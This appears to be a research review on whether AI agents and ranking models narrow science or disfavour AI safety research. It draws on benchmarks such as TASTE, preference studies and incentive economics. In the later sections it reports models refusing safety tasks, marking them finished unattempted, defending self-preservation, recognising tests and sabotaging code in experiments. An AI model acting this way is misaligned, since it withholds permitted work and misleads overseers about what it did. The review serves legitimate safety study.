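Researchers disagree about whether AI narrows the range of ideas before any are scored. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) reports that AI-generated ideas covered a 7.5% smaller range than human papers in the same research areas, and that different models often explored the same parts of an area. He and colleagues measured a much larger effect, 50–70%, over hundreds of rounds. In social science, *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found that at least one of two agents tried a wider range of analyses than human teams did. The two papers' results are compatible, because an agent can analyse a given question in many ways and still propose a narrow range of questions.

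### Finishing the engineering but not the research

Kirgis and colleagues gave two agents unpublished research questions with no score to optimize, and the agents still produced modest work. The agents handled the engineering better than the researchers' collaborators had expected. Nine of the eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents spent their effort poorly. They always tried their most ambitious hypothesis first and dropped ideas after weak tests, so they tended to end up with the least ambitious option. One agent had set aside 42 hours to explore three methods but stopped after five, having seen some early positive results from the first method and ignored the other two. Earlier agents had also stopped too soon, so Kirgis and colleagues had told these agents to explore for at least 48 hours before writing, but they could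 stop earlier if another copy of the model declared the exploration sufficient.

The agents also had their drafts reviewed by AI. Their own reviewer never accepted a paper in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed the fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims, but hardly ever changed direction. Research prioritisation depends on judging whether a problem is serious enough to abandon a project, which is harder than recognising that the problem exists.

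One of the questions came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and was close to safety research, since it concerned how well people can control the personas that language models adopt. The agent made one finding that interested them, which was that training a model to imitate only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by the agents, which gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them but were weak at choosing what to pursue.

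### How long the limits will last

Much of the evidence about agents' weaknesses comes from models that now have successors. Lyu and colleagues used models from early 2026, and Kirgis and colleagues mainly used Opus 4.8. Bansal and colleagues, however, tested Opus 5.5 and other models from the autumn. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, and that later models have usually overcome such limitations within months.

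Their own experiment supports this up to a point. They gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field and told them to make real progress, but supplied no ideas. Within weeks the agents produced more notes, papers and proofs in optimisation and physical science than the two researchers could review in months. The researchers found no major error in the part they had checked, and much of the work looked incremental, like most science. Agents can aim higher when a problem is well defined. Gusev and Bernal Neira also describe OpenAI's announcement that about ten thousand agents had spent 88 hours producing a proof, which a computer then checked, that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The problem was famous and a computer could check the proof, so the agents didn't have to decide what was worth working on or whether they had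 succeeded.

Agents that favor incremental work could still advance capabilities quickly by making thousands of small improvements to a benchmark score. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The same approach would suit safety problems that have good benchmarks, but would help little with those where researchers still have to work out what to measure.

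## How models judge safety research, and whether they lean for or against it

Few safety proposals can be scored on a leaderboard, so a test of how well models judge them needs another standard of quality. Baig and colleagues used the opinions of experienced researchers. Their benchmark, TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), measures how often a model prefers the same safety proposal as an expert does. In August 2026 they reported that the best model agreed with the expert 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts.

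### Building a test from opinions

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have motivated each one, then wrote new proposals in response to such questions. After filtering, 135 new proposals remained, three for each of 45 questions. One was to measure whether a model working inside a monitoring system learns anything that helps it evade the monitor.

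Proposals like these can pass for human work. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two model-written proposals, picked from 40, in the real selection for the fellowship. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, but nobody noticed that a model had written them.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set of three proposals, working alone at first. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores, and recorded their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

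Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers outside their discussion pair 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, but only for judgements held with strong confidence. Across all confidence levels, it was 49%. Averaging the two discussion partners' scores didn't raise agreement, so the conversations seem to have added something that the separate scores lacked.

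To get reliable answers, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. That left 166 pairs. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances cut the number to 92, covering 50 proposals. The "right" answer for each pair is the proposal the researcher preferred.

The 77% for human experts is the rate at which researchers from the other discussion pair agreed with those answers. It is a rough estimate because often no single person had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's score for the first with another's score for the second. On the 50 pairs that allowed a direct comparison, they put agreement at 83%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, so a high score partly means matching that person's taste.

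### Scores close to chance

Nineteen models took the test, scoring from 41% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 60% (Claude Fable 5). Guessing would score 50% on average. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models of the time at long practical tasks, scored 51% and 48%.

With so few pairs, luck matters a great deal. The standard error of a score is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the chance of getting a pair right and n is the number of pairs. For a model that guesses, p is 0.5 and n is 92, which gives 5.2 percentage points. About 95% of the time, such a model would score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 is right at the upper edge of that range.

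Fable 5 also had the highest score of the 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the highest score would have been about 60% on average and the lowest about 40%, almost exactly what Baig and colleagues found. The scores' standard deviation, 5.1 points, is also no larger than guessing would produce. Fable 5's lead could therefore reflect the optimizer's curse.

Fable 5 may still have some real skill. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. But these results all come from the same 92 pairs, so they aren't independent confirmation.

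Changing the instructions also changed the scores a lot. In the main test, Baig and colleagues gave the models the guidelines the researchers had used and asked them to predict a particular researcher's preference. The table compares this version with others.

| Model | Main test | Asked for its own opinion | Without the guidelines | With examples of past judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 60% | 46% | 59% |
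| Kimi K3 | 59% | 60% | 58% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 55% | 40% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 62% | 46% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 47% | 46% | 54% |

Different models score highest in different columns. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, also reached 62% when asked for its own opinion. Examples helped some models and hurt others, and models that had them often relied on crude rules, such as judging by which techniques a given researcher seemed to like. A ten-point gap between two models on this test is therefore weak evidence that one has better judgement. Cutting the standard error to two points would take about 625 pairs.

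All 19 models date from July 2026 or earlier. The scores don't cover Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which Bansal and colleagues tested on capability experiments.

### Order, wording and novelty

Baig and colleagues found that some models gave different probabilities when the two proposals swapped places. The average shift was as large as 25 percentage points, and models with larger shifts tended to score lower. A laboratory can reduce the problem by asking in both orders and averaging the answers, as Baig and colleagues did. Fable 5's answers moved by only about four points after a swap, no more than when it answered the identical question twice.

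The second flaw is harder to remove by averaging. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and the guidelines told judges not to focus on how well they answered it, since all of them did so well enough. The models still based their explanations mainly on fit with the question in 42% of these cases, compared with 5% when the proposals came from different questions. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the pairs from different questions but only 31% of the pairs from the same question. Hiding the question raised its agreement on the same-question pairs to 47%. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but 16 of the 19 models did better on them with the question hidden.

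This flaw could affect which projects a laboratory runs, because a model's ranking of proposals could depend on how the request is worded. If a manager asks which proposals would most improve the next model, a ranking model with this flaw might put the most literal answers first and safety proposals lower, even if the manager cares about safety. A request about making the next model safer might move safety proposals up. This is conjecture, since Baig and colleagues used only safety questions.

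Models and researchers also seem to favour different qualities in a proposal. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was newer, and which a team of two was more likely to finish. The models mostly preferred the proposals they judged more important (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83), but those judgements barely predicted the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). Researchers tended to choose the proposals that the models rated as newer, so the models could apparently identify what researchers liked, but novelty had little to do with the models' own choices.

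Both models and researchers leaned towards the proposal that looked harder to finish. These models did not favour easy projects, as pessimists expect ranking models to do. However, the guidelines said that a project's scope could be adjusted later, and every option was a safety proposal.

### Are models worse at judging safety research than capability research?

The system that Wen and colleagues trained picked the winner in 77% of its pairs of research ideas, while the best model on TASTE scored 60%. This gap does not necessarily mean that models are good at choosing capability research and bad at choosing safety research.

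But the two percentages measure different things. In the capability studies, the right answer is whichever idea did better when somebody ran the experiments. In TASTE it is a researcher's opinion. Wen and colleagues' own figures show how much this can matter. On the 45 pairs that they also gave to specialists, their system was right 64% of the time and the specialists 49%. Suppose they had scored the system by its agreement with the specialists. If the errors of the two were unrelated, the system would have agreed with them this often:

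0.64 × 0.49 + 0.36 × 0.51 ≈ 0.50

A system that predicted results better than the specialists would have appeared to be guessing. Models may likewise judge safety proposals better than their TASTE scores suggest, or worse, because nobody has run the proposed experiments to check whether the researchers were right.

Mistakes in the answers would also lower every model's score. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, two researchers each identify it with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree 77% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time, and a model that agrees with them 60% of the time is right about 64% of the time. Researchers in the same field probably share some mistakes, so the true figures could be lower.

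Part of the difficulty is that safety research is hard to judge, even for people who do it for a living. By the same formula, the researchers' 53% agreement before discussion and filtering implies an accuracy of about 62%. Baig and colleagues used a model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23%, the researchers expected different results, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and only an experiment could settle that. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which no experiment would settle.

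People also find capability research hard to judge, as the specialists' 49% shows. But benchmarks eventually show which capability idea was better, and a model can train on thousands of these results, as Wen and colleagues' system did. The models tested on TASTE had no comparable training on safety proposals, so comparing the 77% with the 60% also means comparing a trained system with untrained ones.

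Critics on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the human researchers also had an advantage on TASTE, because they had discussed the proposals and the models had not. Baig and colleagues accept that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other. But they argue that a good reasoning model should gain more from extra thinking time than from a simulated conversation. Another critic calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which is a short time for a decision about four months of work.

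A better comparison would also hold models to a human standard in capability research, and *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes close to this. Agents read research published up to the end of 2025 in four areas, including machine-learning systems and code generation, and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The benchmark compares these with the papers people published in the same areas in 2026. The agents fell well short of the human choices. They were better at finding the directions people worked on than at turning them into the specific approaches people pursued. *IdeaTaste* tests proposing rather than judging, and the papers people publish aren't always the ones most worth writing. Even so, its results are evidence against the idea that models' weakness is specific to safety, because they match human choices poorly in capability research too.

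Baig and colleagues distinguish judging work that is easy to verify from judging work that is hard to verify, and they think safety and capability research each include both kinds. This fits the evidence better, since models can learn to rank safety ideas that come with a score, such as jailbreaking methods. Safety research would still be at a disadvantage overall, because more of it is hard to verify.

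The result also gives a rough check on the worked example of a laboratory with 1,000 proposals, which assumed a correlation of 0.3 between a ranking model's signal and the true value of a safety proposal. If both follow bell curves, a judge with correlation r picks the better of two random proposals with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

where the arcsine is in radians. For a correlation of 0.3 this is 60%, the same as Fable 5's score. The match is partly luck. TASTE includes only pairs in which a researcher saw a clear difference, so a model would probably do worse on ordinary pairs, while mistakes in the answers push the score the other way. But 0.3 doesn't look unfairly low.

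TASTE always compares one safety proposal with another, so it can't show whether a model would rank safety proposals below capability proposals. We can't infer a bias against safety research, or the lack of one, from how well a model judges it.

### Preferences about strategy and money

In *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, Gundlach (2026) asked models about AI strategy and the long-term future, including decisions about running a leading AI laboratory and dividing philanthropic funds. Models from different companies gave surprisingly similar answers and largely agreed on which causes deserved priority. They generally accepted people handing decisions to AI if the gains in welfare were large enough. Some would also recommend pausing AI development during extremely high economic growth. They disagreed more about human authority and how to enforce a pause.

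These answers don't show a simple preference for capability research. A model willing to recommend a pause might also favour safety research, while one that accepts AI making the decisions might give lower priority to research on keeping people in control. The similarity between companies' models may matter more, because a laboratory that asked a rival's model for a second opinion might get the same answer. Gundlach calls the work exploratory. It took about two weeks, the test costs less than $20 to run, and Gundlach has yet to check how robust the answers are.

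In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models divide money in simple economic games. Most models favoured equal splits, but they moved towards maximising the payoff when the researchers hid the social context. A model might similarly give safety a generous share when asked to divide a research budget, but very little when asked to rank experiments by expected improvement.

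A model's stated preferences matter for research only if they change what it does. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* with five leading models, whose preferences were consistent across two ways of measuring them. All five gave donation advice that matched their own preferences, even to simulated users with different priorities, and refused requests more often when the requests involved entities they liked less. Their preferences had little or no effect on how well they answered factual questions, and no detectable effect on complex tasks. Ranking proposals is a kind of advice, so a model's preferences could influence which experiments a laboratory runs even if it carries out all of them equally well.

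Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) found in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* that, of five models, Claude Opus 4.8 was the most likely to build protections for other models into its experiments on them, such as a way to leave an interaction. It also showed more concern for models of its own family than for others. Safety researchers often put models under pressure to see how they behave, and a model with similar concerns might rank proposals for such experiments lower. The study didn't test how models rank proposals.

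### When people have the final say

A person who reviews a model's advice may not correct for its preferences. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked through a dataset with an AI agent and then recommended a policy. At four points in the analysis, and again for the recommendation, there were two defensible options. Each time, the agent made the best honest case for one of them, chosen by a coin flip that the analysts didn't know about.

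They went along with the agent on 86% of the decisions analyzed, where 50% would have meant it had no influence. Yet more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Suppose a manager faces 100 close choices between a safety project and a capability project, and a model favours the capability project every time. If the manager went along with the model as often as these analysts did, 14 safety projects would go ahead instead of about 50. Managers may resist the model more than the analysts did, since they often have firm views about research and have to answer to colleagues whose projects they reject. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that people choose their research goals, but the trial suggests that a person can make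 the final choice and still follow a model's preference.

### Models that decline safety work

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models the role of a research assistant in an AI laboratory. Some of the simulated tasks concerned safety, such as making a model less likely to protect itself from being replaced or to mistakenly report people to the authorities. Others were ordinary work, such as making a model better at mathematics.

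Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused the safety tasks, but refused ordinary tasks much less often. GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4.1 refused both kinds far less often. Whether the research would change the assistant itself or another model made no overall difference, which suggests that self-protection wasn't the main cause. In explaining their refusals, the models sometimes argued that a model's wish to preserve itself could be valid. At other times they objected to helping with their own training or changing a model in use without proper human approval. Many safety researchers would welcome this second kind of objection.

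Souly and colleagues chose these safety topics because earlier tests had produced unusual reactions to them, so the refusal rates don't apply to safety research in general. But they also encountered refusals in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format text for the study because the research involved deception. In another project, it helped only after a researcher explained in writing why the work mattered, and the early Opus 4.5 refused even then. All four models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

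A model can also decline to judge. Fable 5 refused some of the questions in TASTE, which affected 9 of its 184 results in the main test. Baig and colleagues replaced the missing answers with Fable 5's answers to the same questions in the other order or at lower effort, or with Opus 4.8's answers. A laboratory's ranking software might instead leave a proposal unscored if the model refuses to judge it, which could put that proposal at the bottom of the queue.

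Souly and colleagues found no case of a model deliberately undermining safety research, but they warn that a model might do so only when confident it wouldn't be caught. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found leading models sabotaging code in experimental scenarios, so laboratories can't dismiss the possibility.

### Why bias and intent look alike in the records

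A laboratory might discover that its ranking model has been placing safety proposals lower than its staff would have. Its records would contain the scores, perhaps a sentence explaining each, and a list of the experiments that ran. A middling score with a note that the benefits are uncertain could come from a model with too little data on safety research or from one with a preference against it.

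The models' explanations are poor evidence of the cause because they can be baseless, as with Mule and colleagues' small model. Staff accounts may not help either, since few of Herdagdelen and colleagues' analysts mentioned their agent. Even a refusal can be hard to see. When Souly and colleagues let the models work alone, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often marked a safety task as finished without attempting it, though they sometimes started after two or three reminders. In a summary of completed projects, these unattempted tasks would look like safety research that had produced nothing.

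The people who train a ranking model can also unintentionally bias it. *TastyBench*, a benchmark for research taste, ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations, a measure that favours improvements to algorithms and efficiency. A model trained to predict citation speed would therefore tend to favour capability research over safety research.

A laboratory could learn more by changing only the stated purpose of a proposal. Souly and colleagues did something similar, keeping the research activity the same and replacing the safety goal with an ordinary one. A ranking model could give two scores to a plan for retraining a model, one when the stated aim is to improve its mathematics and one when the aim is to make it more honest. If uncertainty about the training method were the only problem, the two scores should be close. About 200 such pairs would usually be enough to detect a ranking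 model that preferred the capability version 60% of the time.

A gap between the scores would show that the purpose affects the model's judgement, but not why. The model might have learned from past records that safety projects rarely raise a benchmark score. Finding no gap wouldn't be conclusive either, because a model might recognise the test. Souly and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 could tell the study's safety scenarios from real use when asked.

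A model may rank safety proposals low because it lacks data from safety experiments, or because it prefers other work even when it has the data. Safety research loses the same amount of compute either way, but the remedies differ. More experimental results would help a model that lacks data, but they probably wouldn't change the rankings of a model that prefers other work.

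## What short-term measures have done to company research budgets

Companies judged work by what they could measure long before they had ranking models. Economists have studied how this affects work that nobody measures, and some of their best evidence concerns research budgets.

### Two tasks and one score

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay fixed wages when they could pay by results. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher with a bonus for scores may work harder on basic skills and have less time and energy left for the rest.

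In the simplest version of their model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The employer sees only a noisy score for the first, and offers

pay = fixed wage + α × score

where α is the bonus rate. The worker keeps adding hours to a task until the next hour takes more out of them than it brings in. A higher bonus makes more hours on the measured task worthwhile. If the two tasks compete for the same energy, those extra hours make the unmeasured task more tiring, and the worker does less of it.

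If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best bonus rate is

α = b₁ − k × b₂

where b₁ and b₂ are what an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks is worth to the employer, and k is the number of unmeasured hours lost for each measured hour gained. The full formula also lowers the bonus when the score is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

Suppose a researcher likes the job enough to work 40 hours a week without a bonus, 20 on experiments that have benchmark scores and 20 on questions that don't. Each $15 of bonus adds 20 measured hours and removes 10 unmeasured ones, so k is 0.5. A measured hour is worth $30 to the laboratory. The last three columns show the weekly value of the researcher's work when an unmeasured hour is worth $30, $60 or $90. All these numbers are invented.

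| Bonus per measured hour | Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Value at $30 | Value at $60 | Value at $90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | $1,200 | $1,800 | $2,400 |
| $15 | 40 | 10 | $1,500 | $1,800 | $2,100 |
| $30 | 60 | 0 | $1,800 | $1,800 | $1,800 |

If measured and unmeasured hours are both worth $30, the best bonus is $15. A $30 bonus would produce more, but the laboratory would gain less from the extra hours than the researcher would lose by working them. If an unmeasured hour is worth $60, the bonus makes the researcher work up to 60 hours a week and the laboratory gains nothing. If an unmeasured hour is worth $90, the laboratory loses up to $600 a week. A manager who looked only at the scores would see measured work triple in all three cases.

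The effect is most extreme when an hour on either task is equally tiring, so the worker cares only about total hours. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, then leads the worker to put all their effort into it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer should pay a fixed wage. Compute resembles this case, because a chip-hour can run a safety experiment as easily as a capability experiment.

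The formula also allows for tasks that help each other. If work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, k is negative and a bonus increases work on both. Some safety research may benefit from capability research in this way, for example when it requires studying a more capable model.

Employers can avoid the problem if they know that an important task has no measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where a franchisee keeps at least 90% of sales after royalties, while the manager of a company-owned store typically gets no bonus for sales or profit. The franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business, and so has a reason to protect it that a manager with a strong sales bonus would lack.

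They also find that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong bonuses only in the first. OpenAI did the opposite in 2024 when it merged the superalignment team's work into its broader research efforts. By this reasoning, the change would hurt safety research if the leaders of those efforts were judged mainly on how well the next model performed.

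### An optimiser with an incomplete list of goals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a machine with an incomplete objective. People care about several attributes of the world, all of which draw on limited resources, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. Unlike a worker with a bonus, who eventually gets tired, the machine keeps making changes that raise its objective as far as resources allow.

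Under certain conditions, if a machine pursues a fixed objective without limit, people's welfare will provably fall below any given level eventually, whichever attributes the objective includes. Both the objective and people's real preferences must rise with each attribute they cover. Changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad, which holds, for instance, if attributes contribute separately and each becomes less and less valuable relative to the resources it uses. At least one attribute omitted from the objective must also be able to fall low enough to do serious damage.

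In their numerical example, the total value is the sum of four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose a laboratory's model starts with 1 for coding, 1 for speed, 7 for honesty and 7 for security, a total of 16. A machine that optimises only coding and speed raises the total at first, to 20 when all four attributes are at 5. If it continues until honesty and security are at zero, the total falls to 14.1, lower than at the start. Anyone who checked the results early would have concluded that the objective was working.

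The loss stops there because I have not let any attribute fall below zero.

A laboratory's safety budget can't fall below zero, so how much the laboratory loses by neglecting safety research depends on how much harm follows from doing none.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The machine can hold constant every attribute that its objective omits, which is roughly what a ring-fenced budget does for compute. Or people can keep revising the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time. Revision works only if the machine changes things slowly enough for people to react and reduces an omitted attribute only when doing so improves its score on the objective.

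Even a small mistake in the objective can keep an AI system from pursuing its real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a machine that can either stay at a stepping stone or go on to the real goal, after which it must wait a very long time to try again. If the objective gives the stepping stone a twentieth of the goal's reward, the machine gets more reward on average by staying at the stepping stone forever. An agent that got a little credit for each promising pilot run might likewise keep producing pilots, though nobody has shown this in a laboratory.

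These results concern machines that relentlessly pursue one fixed objective. A ranking model has less power than these machines because it only orders the proposals it receives, and people can stop using it.

### Earnings targets

Public companies report their profits every quarter, and investors compare them with analysts' forecasts. Research spending lowers this quarter's profit, while any benefit usually comes years later. A manager who is about to miss a forecast can therefore meet it by cutting research.

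Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed finance executives at 401 companies, and interviewed some of them, for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005). They found that 78% would give up some economic value to make earnings smoother. About 80% said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet a target, according to the press report *Survey Finds Profit Pressure Is Leading to Poor Decisions*. More than half would delay a project they knew would be profitable.

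The 80% figure covers three kinds of spending, so the share who would cut research in particular could be lower. Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part, and what people say in a survey may differ from what they do. But executives had little reason to exaggerate behaviour that makes them look bad.

Many of them defended the practice, saying that investors punish even a small miss so severely that giving up some long-term value is the lesser evil. They were much more reluctant to meet a target through accounting adjustments, even permitted ones, possibly because of the stigma left by the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. If so, the effort to stop accounting adjustments may have encouraged a practice that does more harm to the business.

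### When executives can sell their shares

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, studied what companies did. Chief executives receive much of their pay in shares and options that they can't sell for several years. When some of these vest, the executive can sell them, so the current share price matters more. Companies mostly set the vesting dates years in advance, so the dates are unlikely to depend on how good research opportunities are in a particular quarter. This makes it easier to tell whether the incentive caused a cut in research spending.

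The data covered 26,724 company-quarters, with pay records from 2006 to 2010. When the value of vesting shares and options was one standard deviation higher, annual growth in spending on research and equipment was lower by 0.2% of the company's assets. This equals 11% of the average investment rate, or about $1.8 million a year for a median-sized company. Research spending alone also grew more slowly. In the same quarters, companies were more likely to issue good news about earnings, and chief executives' share sales clustered just after these announcements.

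Edmans and colleagues found the same result when they repeated the analysis using only awards at least two years old. Few boards could forecast a particular quarter that far ahead, so it is less likely that they had arranged for shares to vest when they expected fewer investment opportunities. Edmans and colleagues also describe a study by Ladika and Sautner, in which investment fell after a change in accounting rules led some companies to bring vesting forward.

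It is harder to show that the cuts harmed the companies. Executives may invest too much, in which case worrying about the share price would make them drop wasteful projects. Edmans and colleagues found no other sign of an efficiency drive, as sales growth and the ratio of costs to sales didn't change. But they could observe only how much companies invested, not the quality of the lost projects. In *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, Edmans (2019) still considers harm to the companies difficult to establish.

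A laboratory that found its ranking model had cut safety research would face the same question. Some safety projects are weak, so a smaller share of research for safety doesn't by itself prove that the laboratory lost anything valuable.

### Cancer drugs and the length of trials

Drug companies are a closer comparison because they have to choose among research projects. To win approval for a cancer drug, a company usually has to show that patients live longer. This takes longer to show when most patients would survive for years anyway than when they are very ill. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) describes two prostate cancer trials. The trial in patients whose cancer had spread took 3 years, while the one in patients with early cancer took 18.

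"Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research? Evidence from Cancer Clinical Trials" reports the number of trials from 1973 to 2011 for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, where about 10% of patients survive for five years, had nearly 12,000 trials. Cancers confined to one place, with a five-year survival rate of about 70%, had just over 6,000. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

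The greater danger to people with advanced cancer does not seem to explain the difference. The pattern remained when Budish and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients and, separately, for the years of life lost to each cancer. It also remained when they left out the most advanced cancers. They found it again when they compared stages of the same cancer, so the explanation can't be that some organs are easier to treat.

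These adjustments can't rule out every difference in need or scientific difficulty, so Budish and colleagues also used a difference in what regulators accept as evidence. For leukaemia and other blood cancers, regulators often accept a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as a healthy blood-cell count, instead of evidence of longer survival. Companies can then get trial results quickly even if patients live for many years. Blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and still had 59% more after adjusting for years of life lost.

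Blood cancers had more trials than other cancers only where the surrogate shortened the wait. At low survival rates, where a surrogate saves little time, the two groups had about the same number. If blood cancers attracted more trials because they were easier to study for other reasons, they should have had more at low survival rates too. This is good evidence that delay itself discourages research.

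### How much of the effect is a mistake

Preferring quick research can be justified, because patients benefit sooner from a drug that arrives sooner. To look for a bias, Budish and colleagues compared private companies with public funders, who have less reason to care about profits. Both ran fewer trials where survival was longer, but the drop was steeper for companies. Their estimates imply about 40% fewer public trials and 54% fewer private ones at a survival rate of 70% than at 10%. If companies had responded to delay as public funders did, they would have run nearly a third more trials at the higher survival rate.

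That figure is only a rough guide to how far companies went wrong. Public funders may take on slow projects because companies avoid them, which would exaggerate the bias. Public funders also often test existing drugs for new uses, so companies' earlier choices may limit theirs, which would hide some of the bias. Funding information was missing for about half of the trials. Applied Clinical Trials' *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions* adds that the registry behind the study is a non-random subset of a larger one, which matters if the trials left out differ in length from the rest.

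The history of prevention drugs supports the same conclusion. Regulators had approved six, and all of them had either relied on a surrogate endpoint or gone through publicly funded trials.

Companies could avoid slow research because their managers are impatient or because patents expire. A patent usually lasts 20 years from filing, so a drug that spends 18 of them in trials has little time left to earn money under patent. Budish and colleagues can't tell how much each cause contributes. They note that there was little evidence for or against the claim that companies think too much about the short term. Williams told Drug Discovery News that the finding doesn't mean companies are "doing anything wrong", given their incentives.

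### When a quick measure helps

Surrogate endpoints are the best precedent for the idea that safety research needs more benchmarks. Where regulators accepted an early sign of success, research increased, and survival improved more for blood cancers than for others. Budish and colleagues estimate that if trials for other cancers had been as short, Americans diagnosed in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life. They value those years at $89 billion, but with a very wide range of $7 billion to $172 billion. The estimate includes the benefit of getting answers sooner, so it doesn't measure the harm from companies' short-term bias alone.

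Doctors had good reason to trust the blood-cell measures, which closely track survival. Other surrogates have been less reliable. *Outcomes, Interventions and Funding in Randomised Research Published in High-Impact Journals* cites a review of cancer drugs that regulators approved on surrogate endpoints between 2008 and 2012. Of the 23 that researchers later tested against outcomes such as survival, only 5 helped patients live longer.

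*Surrogate endpoints in oncology* points out that researchers must run many trials to establish that an early sign, or surrogate, predicts the outcome patients care about, which uses up some of the time the surrogate was supposed to save. Safety researchers face a harder problem, because a laboratory may have no safe way to observe the real outcome, although doctors eventually learn whether patients lived longer.

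### Funding that tolerates early failure

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared life scientists in the United States whose funders rewarded research differently. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large research charity, tolerated early failure, judged its scientists on long-term success and let them change direction. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder, used shorter review cycles, expected scientists to deliver specified results and was less forgiving of failed projects.

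Scientists funded by the charity produced highly influential papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists with public grants, and they explored more new topics. Azoulay and colleagues weighted the comparison group to resemble the charity's scientists and compared changes over time, so the difference doesn't simply reflect better scientists at the start. The charity's selectors may still have spotted promise that the data didn't capture. Its scientists also received several advantages at once, so it's hard to say how much tolerance of failure contributed.

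The result weakens the claim that organisations inevitably drift towards quick results. It also complicates the cancer findings, because here the public funder had the shorter horizon. Whether the funder is a company or a government may matter less than how soon it expects results and what happens to a researcher who has none.

### What applies to a ranking model

Training can push a ranking model to favour quick results, even though it has no salary, shares or career to give it a personal reason to do so. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing AI systems to writing contracts, since both involve turning what people want into rules that steer another party's behaviour. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, benchmark results served as the incentive, as a bonus does for an employee.

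A general-purpose model that a laboratory asks to follow its priorities is more like an employee on a fixed wage. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, such an employee will divide a normal week's work however the employer likes. But GPT-4.1 could hardly predict winners before it was trained to do so. A laboratory may therefore have to choose between a model that ranks capability experiments well and one that gives more weight to unscored work, unless it uses a different model for each.

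The people who choose the ranking model's training data have careers, and often shares in the company. A research director whose reputation depends on the next model has a reason to train the ranking model on benchmark gains. That decision could affect thousands of rankings, including those requested by managers who don't share the director's incentives. In such a case, company incentives would have caused the model's bias, so the two would not be rival explanations.

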